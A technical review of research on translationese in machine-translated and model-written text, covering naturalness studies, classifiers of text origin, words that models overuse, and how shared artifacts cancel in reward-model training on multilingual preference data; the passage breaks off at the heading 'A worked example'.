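Language models learn from enormous amounts of native text before anyone trains them to translate, so one might expect their translations to read naturally. Li and colleagues tested this on translations of 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents came from news sites, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Quora.

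Li and colleagues used five models: two versions of ALMA, a language model specialised for translation, and the general models Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also ran each GPT model with two further prompts, making nine settings and 2,700 translations in all. Three expert translators, who did not know which model had produced each text, marked every passage that sounded unnatural because it followed the source too literally. The researchers counted a document as significantly affected if these passages made up more than 20% of its length.

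By this standard, 45% of the Chinese translations and 51% of the English ones were significantly affected. Mistral-7B had the highest rate in Chinese, at 76%. Most of the marked passages were sentences that kept the source's structure, such as a Chinese sentence with "in the task" at the end, as in English. These outnumbered overly literal phrases, such as 遭受 for "suffer", by about two to one in Chinese and five to one in English.

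The annotators saw the source text beside each translation, which probably made literal phrasing easier for them to notice than for someone reading only a chatbot's answer. They marked no native documents, so it is unclear how often they would have objected to ordinary native prose. The models are several generations old, and current ones probably do better.

**Asking for naturalness, and asking for a second draft.** The extra prompts tested whether a model can avoid the problem if told to. One asked for a translation that was fluent, accurate and typical of the target language. The other made the same demands but gave the model its own finished translation to polish. The results for GPT-4 were:

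| Prompt | English to Chinese | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | 43% | 50% |
| Translate, with naturalness specified | 35% | 53% |
| Polish an existing translation | 25% | 42% |

Polishing also helped GPT-3.5 in both directions, while specifying naturalness helped it in one and hurt it in the other. The 20% cut-off makes these differences look larger than they are, because many documents lie close to it. On average, polishing reduced the share of marked passages in GPT-4's Chinese translations from 20% to 14%, a real improvement, and in its English translations only slightly, from 21% to 19%. Specifying naturalness did not change the English average.

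Li and colleagues argue that models can write naturally but learn to translate literally when developers fine-tune them on example translations. The three translators annotated a sample of 500 English-Chinese and German-English examples from ALMA's training data, which comes largely from standard translation benchmarks. More than a fifth of the text was unnatural in 40.4% of the Chinese examples and 34.2% of the English ones.

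They then fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on about 31,600 examples. One version of each model learned from the original reference translations, another from GPT-4's direct translations, and a third from the original references after GPT-4 had polished them. The translators ranked the output of the three Llama versions from 1 (most natural) to 3:

| Training translations | English to Chinese | German to English |
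|---|---|---|
| Original references | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4's direct translations | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| References polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

GPT-4 wrote or rewrote the training text for the last two versions, so exposure to GPT-4's wording alone can't explain why the polished version did best. An automatic estimate of translation quality also rose slightly, which suggests that the more natural style did not make the translations less accurate. Polishing the training data lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish the finished model's output. Training on polished references also lowered perplexity when translating from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic.

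Removing bad examples is a remedy that takes fewer resources. Li and colleagues ranked the training examples by perplexity and discarded the least natural. Discarding 20% improved both naturalness and estimated quality, and naturalness kept improving up to 40%, but removing too many examples damaged both. Perplexity is a rough guide to what the translators disliked, since its correlation with the share of text they marked was only 0.34 in Chinese and 0.21 in English.

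These experiments are good evidence that training data contributes to literal translation, but they don't show that it is the only cause, because a second draft may help for other reasons. Marmonier and colleagues asked language models for a series of translations of the same passage, each better than the last, without mentioning naturalness or literal phrasing. The translations became steadily less literal. Human translators also often start with a literal version and move away from it as they revise.

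Polishing translated responses with a language model is a promising way to reduce translationese in preference data, but the model then writes the final version of each response it polishes. If a developer polishes only the chosen responses, a reward model could learn to recognise that model's style.

### Telling machine-translated Chinese from native Chinese

Kong and Macken looked for differences that a program could detect, whether or not readers minded them. They collected 2,000 articles from the Chinese news organisations *People's Daily* and Xinhua, and 200 English articles from publications such as *The Economist* and *The Guardian*. Five neural systems and six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, translated the English articles into Chinese in late 2024.

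Classifiers distinguished the native Chinese from the neural systems' translations with 98.8% accuracy, and from the language models' translations with 98.7%. Kong and Macken conclude that there is too little evidence to say language models have reduced translationese. But with accuracy this close to 100%, the test could hardly have detected an improvement, because a translation can become much more natural and still be easy to identify.

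The accuracy also reflects differences in subject and house style, because the native articles came from Chinese state media and the translated ones from British and other English-language journalism. Human translations of the English articles would have helped separate these differences from the effects of translation, but the study did not include any.

The individual features are more useful for prediction. The median native text had about 50 characters per sentence, and the median translation fewer than 40. Chinese writers often use a comma where English writers would start a new sentence, so the systems were probably keeping the English full stops. The translations also used words for "but" and "however" more than twice as often as native texts. Kong and Macken attribute this to the English originals, which use such words more often, and to the systems, which translate each one literally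 where a Chinese writer would restructure the sentence.

Classifiers could tell the neural systems' translations from the language models' only 69% of the time. The language models used a more varied vocabulary, and the neural systems used about twice as many brackets. DeepL and some other neural systems tended to give a person's name in Chinese, followed by the English in brackets. The theory of translation universals would not have predicted this pattern, which is a good reason to read a sample of a system's output before finalising a list of predictions.

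### Predictions by feature

Idioms are likely to show interference, because translating each word separately loses the meaning of the whole. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Google's translation service translated English sentences containing verbal idioms (such as "kick the bucket") worse than ordinary sentences. The effect was largest in Czech and almost absent in German. The two GPT models had almost no trouble translating verbs with particles.

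Machine translations tend to stay closer to the source's length than human translations do, and Toral found this in all six comparisons. Human translations are often longer than their source, as explicitation would predict. A machine-translated answer is therefore likely to be long if the English answer was long, regardless of how long a native writer would have made it.

The table gives predictions for text that a machine has translated from English, compared with native text of the same kind.

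| Feature | Prediction | Main cause | Evidence from machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary range | Narrower across the dataset, but less so with language models | Simplification, amplified by likely renderings | Toral; Vanmassenhove and colleagues; Kong and Macken |
| Word choice | More very common words, and fewer words with no English counterpart | Likely renderings; interference | Vanmassenhove and colleagues, for common words only |
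| Word forms | Fewer rare inflected forms | Likely renderings | Vanmassenhove and colleagues |
| Sentence structure | Order and sentence breaks closer to English | Interference | Toral; Li and colleagues; Kong and Macken |
| Connectives | More of those that English uses more than the target language | Interference, perhaps with explicitation | Kong and Macken |
| Function words | Frequencies closer to English where the target language allows a choice | Interference | Mostly indirect, from word-class sequences |
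| Idioms | Literal or less accurate renderings, depending on the language | Interference | *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions* |
| Length | Closer to the length of the English text | Interference | Toral |

The prediction about sentence structure is the safest, because three groups found the effect with different methods. The prediction about function words depends mainly on the studies of human translation. The prediction that words such as the Finnish *toisaalta* will be missing also comes from human translation, though a system that follows the source closely should be even less likely than a human translator to produce them.

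Each row needs a specific word or construction for each language pair. For Swedish, the row on word choice might become a count of the *sak* phrases that Kunz and colleagues describe. For Chinese, the row on connectives becomes a count of 但是 and 然而.

### Where the predictions fail

**Explicitation is irregular.** Language models sometimes add helpful information, as a good human translator would. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe Italian translations that changed "Biden's DOJ" to the Italian for "Biden's Department of Justice" and "Al's was around the corner" to the Italian for "Al's shop was around the corner". They note that only some models do this well.

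Models also add details that the source doesn't support. One Dutch translation added "North Korea's" to a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and an Italian one called a view of the sea "breathtaking". Vasileva and Sim examined 197 English-to-Italian translations from 2023, and translators had found unsupported additions in 22 of them. A detection program that looked for Italian words with no English counterpart wrongly flagged another 59, only three of which were explicitation. Most of the rest came from faulty word matching or ordinary differences in phrasing.

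In that sample, invented additions were more common than helpful ones, although the program could not detect additions of a single word. A developer can't safely predict that translated responses will be more explicit than native ones, or that they will contain more connectives when English doesn't use more of them than the target language. *Assessing Crosslingual Discourse Relations in Machine Translation* (2018) cites research showing that human translators often remove connectives as well as add them, so a system could have learned to do either.

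**Newer systems are less literal.** Marmonier and colleagues compared human translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties with those of two neural systems and six language models. They combined six measures of how closely a translation follows its source, including similarity of word order and of grammatical structure. Human translations were significantly less literal than those of every system, but the gap was considerably smaller for recent language models. A developer who uses a recent model should therefore still expect its translations to be more literal than human ones, but by less than the older studies found, and may need more text to detect the difference.

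Kong and Macken's comparison suggests that much of the lost vocabulary has also returned. That doesn't guarantee variety across a whole dataset, because, as *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) points out, diversity is not a property of a single translation. For example, ten thousand answers could each have a rich vocabulary and still all use the same synonym for a given word.

**Language models edit human and machine text differently.** When Marmonier and colleagues gave language models human translations to improve, the models tended to leave literal passages alone and revise idiomatic ones, the reverse of what human editors did. Most of the models' changes still made the text less literal, but a model used to polish both native and translated responses might rewrite some of the most natural phrases in the native text and miss literal ones in the translations.

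**The comparison text may not be native.** *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* reports that much of the web text in smaller languages is itself machine-translated. A developer who collects "native" answers from the web in one of these languages may be comparing one set of translations with another. The predicted differences would then shrink or disappear, even if the dataset were full of translationese.

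## Predicting what a language model's own writing looks like

Models wrote many of the responses in non-English preference data directly in the target language, as Claude did for Pombal and colleagues. If such text resembles a translation from English, a developer can reuse the predictions made for machine-translated data. The evidence that it does is mixed. Models' German and Spanish writing shares some features with translations, but it also has features that appear in their English writing and that no theory of translation predicts.

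### Why a model's writing might resemble a translation

A model writing in German has no English text to translate, so the argument that its German will resemble a translation has to be indirect. Its three premises are that models work partly through English-like internal representations, that they were trained on a great deal of translated text, and that they favour likely wording, which would exaggerate any patterns they had learned.

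*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (Valentini, Wright and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Schut and colleagues showing that models pass through English-like internal representations between reading a prompt and producing a word, even when the prompt is in another language. The effect was stronger in models with less diverse training data. If a model forms something like an English sentence before it chooses German words, the German could keep traces of the English. But a representation that resembles an English word may stand for a concept that all the model's languages share, and such a concept would not carry English word order or articles into the German.

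Training on translated text could make a model produce translationese even if it does no internal translation, because models imitate their training data. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* cites evidence that models instruction-tuned on translated examples have weaker preferences for idiomatic language. But models are also trained on a great deal of native German and Spanish, and outsiders can't predict which influence will dominate without knowing the proportions.

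Language models prefer likely wording in their own writing as well as in translations, and *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes the result as fluent but "too probable". However, a chatbot's most likely wording can differ from what human writers use most. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, ranked the English words that GPT-4.1-mini overuses, then repeated the test with settings that let the model choose less likely words more often. The rankings barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.976, so the preference for these words comes from the probabilities the model has learned, not from always choosing the most likely option.

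### Testing model-written text with a translation classifier

Valentini and colleagues tested the prediction in English, German, Spanish, Greek and Pashto. For each language they trained a classifier to separate native text from human translations, using features from Volansky's work such as function words and part-of-speech sequences. The training data contained no machine output, so the classifiers couldn't learn the quirks of a particular system.

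The German, Spanish and Greek texts were chunks of about 2,000 tokens from Europarl speeches, and the translated ones were all from English. The English classifier was trained on translations from ten languages, and the Pashto classifier on ten-sentence Wikipedia extracts. On human text, the classifiers' accuracy was above 99% in every language except Pashto, where it was 87.5%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B then wrote new speeches, each continuing from a given first sentence. In Pashto, they wrote new Wikipedia extracts instead. Translated instructions might encourage translationese, so native speakers of German and Spanish wrote the instructions for those languages in their own words. But the first sentences seem to have come from English speeches, so the models may have been continuing a translated sentence.

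The same models also translated human-written English speeches. The table gives the share of each kind of text that the classifier labelled as translated.

| Text | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini, writing directly | 60.2% | 56.6% |
| Llama, writing directly | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Gemini, translating human text | 100% | 99.6% |
| Llama, translating human text | 100% | 95.3% |

Given their accuracy, the classifiers would have labelled less than 1% of native German or Spanish text as translated. The models' own writing therefore falls between native and translated text. Each classifier has only two labels, and anything unusual about a model's style can push a text towards either one, so the result doesn't mean that Gemini translated 60% of its speeches internally.

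The models' English texts help to separate translation from model style, because a model writing in English can't be translating from English. The classifier labelled some of these texts as translated, which suggests that part of the effect has nothing to do with translation. But when Valentini and colleagues trained the classifier on Europarl-UdS, a cleaner version of the corpus limited to confirmed native speakers, they found little or no translationese in the models' English. This classifier still labelled 18–26% more of the German texts as translated than of the English ones.

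For the second comparison, Google Translate translated English texts written by the models and by humans. Both sets went through the same translation system, so any difference in how the classifier labels them should come from the models' style. Llama's English speeches, once machine-translated into Spanish, looked less translated to the classifier than the speeches it wrote directly in Spanish. Valentini and colleagues traced this to articles. Llama's texts used *el* ("the") less than half as often as Gemini's or human texts, and frequent use of *el* makes the classifier more likely to label a text as translated.

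The cleaner corpus also shows that the original classifiers had learned more than translationese. Accuracy on human text fell to 96.7% in German and 88.5% in Spanish, and the classifier recognised 60.6% of Llama's German translations, down from 100%. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller amount of training text. The difference between German and English is better evidence than any single percentage in the table.

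**Common and conspicuous words.** In German, the word that best distinguished native from translated text was *auch* ("also"), which is more frequent in native text. *Äußerst* ("extremely") was a sign of translation. Gemini and Llama largely avoided *äußerst*, but they used *auch* at a rate closer to that of translations than of native text. German speakers often use *auch* as a particle where English has no equivalent, so its shortage may resemble that of the Finnish *toisaalta*. Valentini and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences removes the conspicuous signs of translation but leaves unusual frequencies of common words. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

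Native speakers also judged 60 sentences in each language without knowing where they came from. The German annotator marked none of Gemini's sentences as translated and 37.5% of Llama's. In Spanish the figure was 28.6% for both models. Each percentage is based on only about seven sentences, because the 60 covered nine kinds of text. The annotators were among the paper's authors, and they saw single sentences instead of the long chunks given to the classifier. In their explanations, they mostly mentioned odd words or word combinations.

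The models' writing looked less translated in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of internal translation, because one might expect a model to depend most on English in the languages with the least training data. Valentini and colleagues suggest that translations from English make up less of the training data in Greek and Pashto, or that the flexible word order of these languages hides English patterns.

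The Pashto result is weak evidence either way, because some of the "native" Wikipedia articles may be translations. The Greek result doesn't have this problem and fits the training-data explanation better, but nobody has tested that explanation on models whose training data is public.

Both models are several generations old, and most of the texts were parliamentary speeches. The experiment gives reason to expect some translationese in model-written German and Spanish, but the percentages may not apply to a current chatbot's answer about cooking or tax.

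### What happens when a model rewrites English

A model's own habits are easier to see in English because no second language interferes. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) gave 300 personal stories to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three prompts asked each model to improve the story, rewrite it, or improve it while keeping the author's voice, which produced 2,700 rewrites.

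When asked only to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 measures of style in the same direction. Twelve of the 13 also moved the same way whether the source was an oral-history transcript, a Reddit post or a written recollection. The exception was contractions such as "can't", which became rarer in the transcripts but slightly more common in the recollections, where they had been less frequent.

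Some of these changes match what translation scholars predict for translated text, and others contradict it:

| Feature | Change in the rewritten stories | Prediction from translation research |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical diversity | Up 53% | Down (simplification) |
| Share of function words | Down 8% | Up (simplification) |
| Causal connectives, such as "because" | Down | Up (explicitation) |
| Contractions | Down 31% | Down, if formal writing is the norm (normalisation) |
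| Differences between texts | Smaller | Smaller (levelling out) |

Levelling out had the weakest support in studies of human translation, but it is well supported here. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 45 of 58 features. Individual style also became hard to recognise. When a program matched each rewrite to the most similar of the 300 originals, it found the right one for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but for only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% expected from guessing.

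The models' rewrites did not show the predicted simplification, at least within a single text. The models replaced repeated everyday words with synonyms and used words that were 8.5% longer on average. The rewrites also had lower perplexity than the originals, so their wording was more predictable even though it was more varied.

*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared human and model-written text in nine English collections using Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to r^(−α). A larger α means frequency falls faster as words become rarer. In eight of the nine collections, the models spread their usage more evenly than humans did across the 2,000 most common words. Beyond that point, word frequency fell faster in the model-written text in all nine.

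In one collection of forum answers, α for the rarer words rose from 1.65 to 1.85 when Llama 3 rewrote the text. At those values, the 20,000th most common word is 44 times rarer than the 2,000th in the human text, and 71 times rarer in the model's. The models thus seem to use a wide range of familiar words but few unusual ones. A developer could miss this shortage by measuring vocabulary one response at a time.

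The rewriting study did not compare the models with human editors, who might also remove repetition and contractions when asked to improve a story. But the changes were about as large when the prompt said "rewrite" instead of "improve", and asking the models to keep the author's voice reduced the average effect by only 32%. The sizes of the changes also may not carry over to answers that a model writes from scratch.

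### Overused words

Translation theory doesn't predict that models will favour particular words such as "delve" and "underscore". These words are rare in human writing, and models overuse them even when writing directly in English.

Juzek measured such preferences in 34 languages. For each language, GPT-4.1-mini read the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences published before ChatGPT's release and wrote continuations. Juzek then compared the first twelve words of each continuation with those of the real second half. The score for a word was

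log[(model count + ½) / (human count + ½)],

where each count is the number of continuations containing the word. "Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's English continuations and 16 of the journalists', giving a score of 5.75. "Additionally" appeared in 421 and none.

Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including German *betonen*, Finnish *korostaa* and Chinese 强调. Nouns for "importance" or "priority" were on the lists for 20 languages, and adjectives such as "innovative" were on the lists for 18. Juzek made each list separately from untranslated news, so translated source sentences can't explain the overlap.

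Ordinary interference can't explain the overuse of *betonen* either, because a translator working from human English would write it about as often as English writers write "emphasize". The model overuses the word in both languages, so any interference would have to come from the model's own version of English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) explains how this could happen. If models learn to overuse certain words late in training, from data that is mostly English, the words they overuse in other languages should be translations or formal near-equivalents of the English ones. A developer can check this prediction by translating a list of the words a model overuses in English and counting how often the translations appear in its output in other languages.

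### Whether human feedback produces the overused words

*Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused when writing abstracts. "Delves" had risen from 0.21 to 14.38 occurrences per million words. The 21 words were far rarer in Wikipedia, news and older scientific abstracts than in ChatGPT's writing, so ordinary training text seemed an unlikely cause. They were also not especially common in any regional variety of English, which counts against a popular theory that "delve" came from the English of African workers who rated responses.

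That left the later stages of training, including human feedback. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words, but found no significant overall preference. Participants tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 abstracts. One had only its initial training (the base model), and the other had also been through instruction tuning and preference training. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's continuations and 51.4 times in the fully trained model's, while "underscore" appeared 4.3 and 124.9 times. Of 32 words that earlier studies had listed as typical of AI, 28 were more common in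 the fully trained model's continuations.

For the preference experiment, Llama wrote hundreds of versions of each abstract. Juzek and Ward paired versions of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, chosen to resemble the workers who rate responses for AI companies. In the 4,039 choices left after exclusions for inattention, participants preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

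This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Juzek and Ward report a significant result from a test that treats every choice as independent, although each participant made as many as 20 choices. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and abstracts, but the significance they report from it is for the difference between 52.4% and zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors from 50%, short of the usual threshold for significance.

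If it is real, even a preference this small among raters could lead a model to use the favoured words much more often. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by e^(difference/β). If β is 0.05, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the version with more favoured words by about seven.

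However, the raters may not like all the favoured words. They chose the version with more of these words 46.6% of the time when it included "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward had not planned this comparison, but the result is a problem for their explanation because "nuanced" showed the largest increase of any word in Llama.

Supervised fine-tuning is the main alternative explanation. Llama's developers used both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so comparing the base model with the final one can't separate their effects. *The One-Word Census* (2026) could separate them for models whose developers had published a version after each stage. It asked models questions with one-word answers and measured how much their answers agreed. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most popular one across models rose from 23% to 54% after supervised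 fine-tuning, the largest increase at any training stage. When asked to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity". It began to after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then made that choice less common.

Part of that change was the model learning to answer questions, and one-word answers may tell us little about prose. Still, the result shows that a model can come to favour a word before any preference training. Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, offer a score that compares human text, base models and finished models across six model families. The score helps identify words that became more common after the initial training, but separating the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training also requires the version of the model between those two stages.

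*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that developers may have trained recent base models partly on other models' output. If a base model already overuses "underscore" as a result, comparing it with later versions would understate the effect of the later training stages.

There is good evidence that overused words come largely from the later stages of training, but the evidence that human preferences are responsible is only suggestive. *Artificial Epanorthosis* extends the explanation from words to epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a statement while making it, but acknowledges that this is an inference from the work on vocabulary.

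### Markdown, dashes and the marks of a particular model

Chatbots often add headings, bullet points and bold type that nobody requested, using Markdown, symbols that software converts into formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models to write essays, first without restrictions and then in plain prose with no Markdown. The restriction removed almost all the formatting, but many models kept using em dashes.

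Without restrictions, GPT-4.1 used 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while Meta's Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.2 but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Em dash frequency is therefore a poor way to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text, though it easily separates GPT-4.1 from Llama.

Freeburg suggests that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries with dashes, and that later training strengthens or suppresses the habit. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words and the fully trained version used none, which supports the claim about later training. The link to Markdown is more speculative, because the em dash isn't a Markdown symbol and the base model could have learned it from ordinary prose.

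Vocabulary also differs between models. Juzek compared rankings of overused English words and found a correlation of 0.96 between two versions of GPT-4.1, 0.85 between GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, and only 0.46 between GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini. Sentence structure can differ even when models make similar changes overall. In the rewritten stories, GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per story, while Claude split them, leaving nine more.

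These differences matter most when one model wrote most of the chosen responses and another wrote most of the rejected ones, as in Dang and colleagues' data. A prediction about model-written data should therefore name the model as well as the language. For German, a developer might predict that GPT-4.1's answers will use *betonen* more often than native answers, and that Gemini's will use *auch* less often.

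## Measuring the artifacts in a dataset and testing whether they predict the labels

A developer with a list of predicted artifacts can count them in the responses, then check whether they appear more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Translationese can be common in a dataset yet unrelated to its labels, and a reward model can learn to favour or penalize translated responses even when the dataset contains only a few.

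### Counting the predicted features

Ideally, the dataset records whether each response is a translation, which system translated it and which model wrote the original. Without these records, the developer can build a comparison set by machine-translating some English answers and asking native speakers to answer the same prompts.

The features to count should come from the predictions for that language pair. Function words are a useful addition in any language, because their frequency depends little on the subject. For their 2015 corpus, Rabinovich and colleagues found that 200 chunks of about 2,000 tokens, half of them translated, were usually enough to detect translation reliably from function words. That is about 400,000 tokens, or 2,000 chatbot answers of 200 tokens each, with translated and original answers joined into separate chunks. Testing whether the features predict the labels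 requires a count for each response, because chunks can't show which response in a pair has more translationese.

The size of a difference matters more than its statistical significance. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models translate the same English passages into Chinese twice, once literally and once idiomatically. Function words made up 50.2% of the literal versions and 46.5% of the idiomatic ones. The type-token ratios were almost identical, at 0.734 and 0.739, but the difference was still highly significant (p = 0.000007) because there were so many passages.

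### Training a classifier of origin

A classifier combines the features into one judgment, as Valentini and colleagues' classifiers did for model-written speeches. The developer trains it on equal numbers of translated and native responses and tests it on responses to prompts it has not seen. If responses to the same prompt appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can learn that answers about a certain subject are usually translations and score well without detecting translation itself.

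If the origin of every response is unknown, a clustering program can still divide the text into two groups. Clustering by function words, Rabinovich and colleagues were 92% accurate in separating native English speeches in Europarl from speeches translated from French. They were only 77% accurate on novels, where differences of author, period and genre obscured the effect of translation. Clustering splits text along its largest difference, which in chatbot data might be between code and prose.

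### When the classifier learns the topic

A classifier's high accuracy can be misleading even when the labels are correct. *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification* (Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues, 2023) studied 42,000 German paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originals and half translations from Spanish. Earlier work had found that a neural classifier trained on this data relied partly on place names. A paragraph that mentioned Barcelona was probably a translation, because Spanish members talk about Spain more than German members do. The paper calls this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

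To estimate how much topic alone could reveal, Borah and colleagues used programs that group texts by subject without knowing which are translations. They then guessed the more common origin within each topic. The share of correct guesses is

(1/M) × Σ max(Oᵢ, Tᵢ),

where M is the number of paragraphs, and Oᵢ and Tᵢ are the numbers of originals and translations in topic i. For example, a topic with 75 originals and 25 translations contributes 75 correct guesses.

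The result was between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on the method and the number of topics. Borah and colleagues recommend judging classifiers on this data against a "topic floor" of 0.62 instead of 0.5. The floor is an upper limit on the effect of topic, since some of the "topics" may reflect translators' vocabulary. It also rises automatically as topics get smaller, because a topic with one paragraph always gives a correct guess. Recalculating the floor with randomly shuffled labels would show how much of it comes from small topics.

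They also tested the effect of names directly by replacing the names of people, places and organisations with general tags, which lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92% to 89%. This drop probably understates the effect, because the program that looked for names found only 42% of those in a hand-checked sample. When they replaced every word with its word class, which removes nearly all of the topic, accuracy was 78%. This is well above the topic floor, so the translations differed from the originals in grammar.

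The same mistake can occur with preference data. Translated answers often respond to prompts by English speakers, so a classifier trained to distinguish them from Korean forum posts could learn to rely on topics such as Thanksgiving and American tax forms. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) similarly reports that much of the apparent signal in a first analysis of two datasets, which did not control for topic, came from which government agency or joke contest a text belonged to.

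The best way to control for topic is to compare answers to the same prompt. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one response's counts from the other's removes most of the effect of topic. If the prompts differ, the developer can restrict the classifier to function words and parts of speech, mask names, and test it on topics absent from its training data.

### Scoring the degree of translationese

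A classifier sorts text into two groups, but some translations are much more literal than others. The Translationese-index gives each translation a score. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one small language model on literal translations and another on idiomatic translations of the same passages. For a translation y of a source text x, the index is

log P_literal(y | x) − log P_idiomatic(y | x),

where each P is the probability that one of the models assigns to the translation. Subject and genre should affect both probabilities about equally, so the subtraction removes most of their influence.

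The model trained on idiomatic translations still assigned higher probabilities to literal ones, so using its probabilities alone to measure naturalness would have ranked most pairs backwards.

Liu and colleagues trained the index and several alternatives on translations of *Oliver Twist* by one language model. They then tested how often each method could tell literal from idiomatic translations:

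| Method | *Oliver Twist*, same translator | Modern texts, different translator |
|---|---|---|
| Translationese-index | 95.8% | 90.5% |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 94.7% | 87.2% |
| Neural classifier (XLM-RoBERTa) | 95.0% | 68.9% |
| Classifier using linguistic features | 71.0% | 63.8% |

The comparison favours the first two methods, because Liu and colleagues chose the best cut-off for these methods' scores on each test set. Even so, the neural classifier's fall to 68.9% suggests that it had partly learned the novel instead of the translation style. The reward model's result is a warning for anyone who trains one, because about 1,000 pairs were enough to teach it a preference based on literalness that carried over to new genres and another translator.

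The index was developed mainly for English to Chinese, and its accuracy fell to about 80% on German and French. It also needs the source text, which native responses in preference data don't have. A developer could train the two models without sources, as Freitag and colleagues did in 2022 to estimate the naturalness of translations. But if one model is trained on native text and the other on translations of different texts, topic can affect the score again.

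The index correlated only weakly with standard automatic measures of translation quality, so filtering a dataset with one of those measures may not remove the translationese.

### Checking a sample with native readers

Native readers can judge whether a measured trace is noticeable, and whether it is a fault or only an artifact. Their judgments are much more consistent on extreme cases than on ordinary ones. When Liu and colleagues showed three readers deliberately literal and idiomatic translations of the same text, the majority identified the literal one in 92% of pairs. The readers' kappa was 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

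With ordinary machine translations, kappa among five readers was only 0.29, and all five agreed on 39 of 150 pairs. The best-correlated version of the index matched the majority in 85% of those pairs, but in only 58% of the pairs that split the readers three to two. Often each translation was more literal than the other in some places, so neither was clearly more literal overall.

One or two readers are therefore too few to check ordinary translated responses. Liu and colleagues' readers and Li and colleagues' annotators saw the English source, but readers who check preference data should see only the answers, with native ones mixed in. Asking them about naturalness and accuracy separately would help distinguish stiff answers from wrong ones.

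### Why a shared artifact cancels

Once each response has a score for translationese, the developer can test it against the labels. The Bradley-Terry rule implies that only differences within pairs matter. Suppose that a reward model's score has two parts,

r(x, A) = q(x, A) + b × t(A),

where q is the quality of response A to prompt x, t is the amount of translationese in A, and b is the bonus for it, or the penalty if b is negative. The gap between two responses is then

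q(x, A) − q(x, B) + b × [t(A) − t(B)].

If both responses have the same amount of translationese, the last term is zero and b has no effect on the loss. Training on that pair then neither rewards translationese nor corrects a bias the model already has. This is the argument for translating both responses in a pair with the same system, though the translations can still differ in how literal they are.

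The argument fails when translation damages some kinds of response more than others. Translation may damage a joke or a piece of code more than a short refusal, and the English label may then be wrong for the translated pair. This may have happened in the work of Hong and colleagues, who translated whole pairs. Their Llama-based reward model trained on Chinese translations was right in only 52.6% of Chinese reasoning comparisons, which include mathematics and code. The same model trained on the English originals reached 79.3% on the same test, so the test was still usable. In ordinary chat, the model trained on translations did better, at 68.7% against 54.7%.

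Damage to the code and mathematics in the training pairs could explain this pattern, but Hong and colleagues argue that English data has a general advantage because training on the other languages disrupts what the base model has already learned more than training on English does. Native readers could relabel a sample of translated pairs, sorted by type of response, to measure directly how many labels had become wrong.

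Cancellation also fails when the finished reward model scores text of mixed origin. The model may have a bias from its initial training or from other preference data, and training on pairs with a shared artifact doesn't remove it. If b is −1 and t is 1 for translated text and 0 for native text, the bias has no effect on the comparison between two translated responses, but the model gives a translated response only a 27% chance of being preferred to an equally good native one. The same bias would affect a policy whose own responses vary in how translated they sound.

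### A worked example

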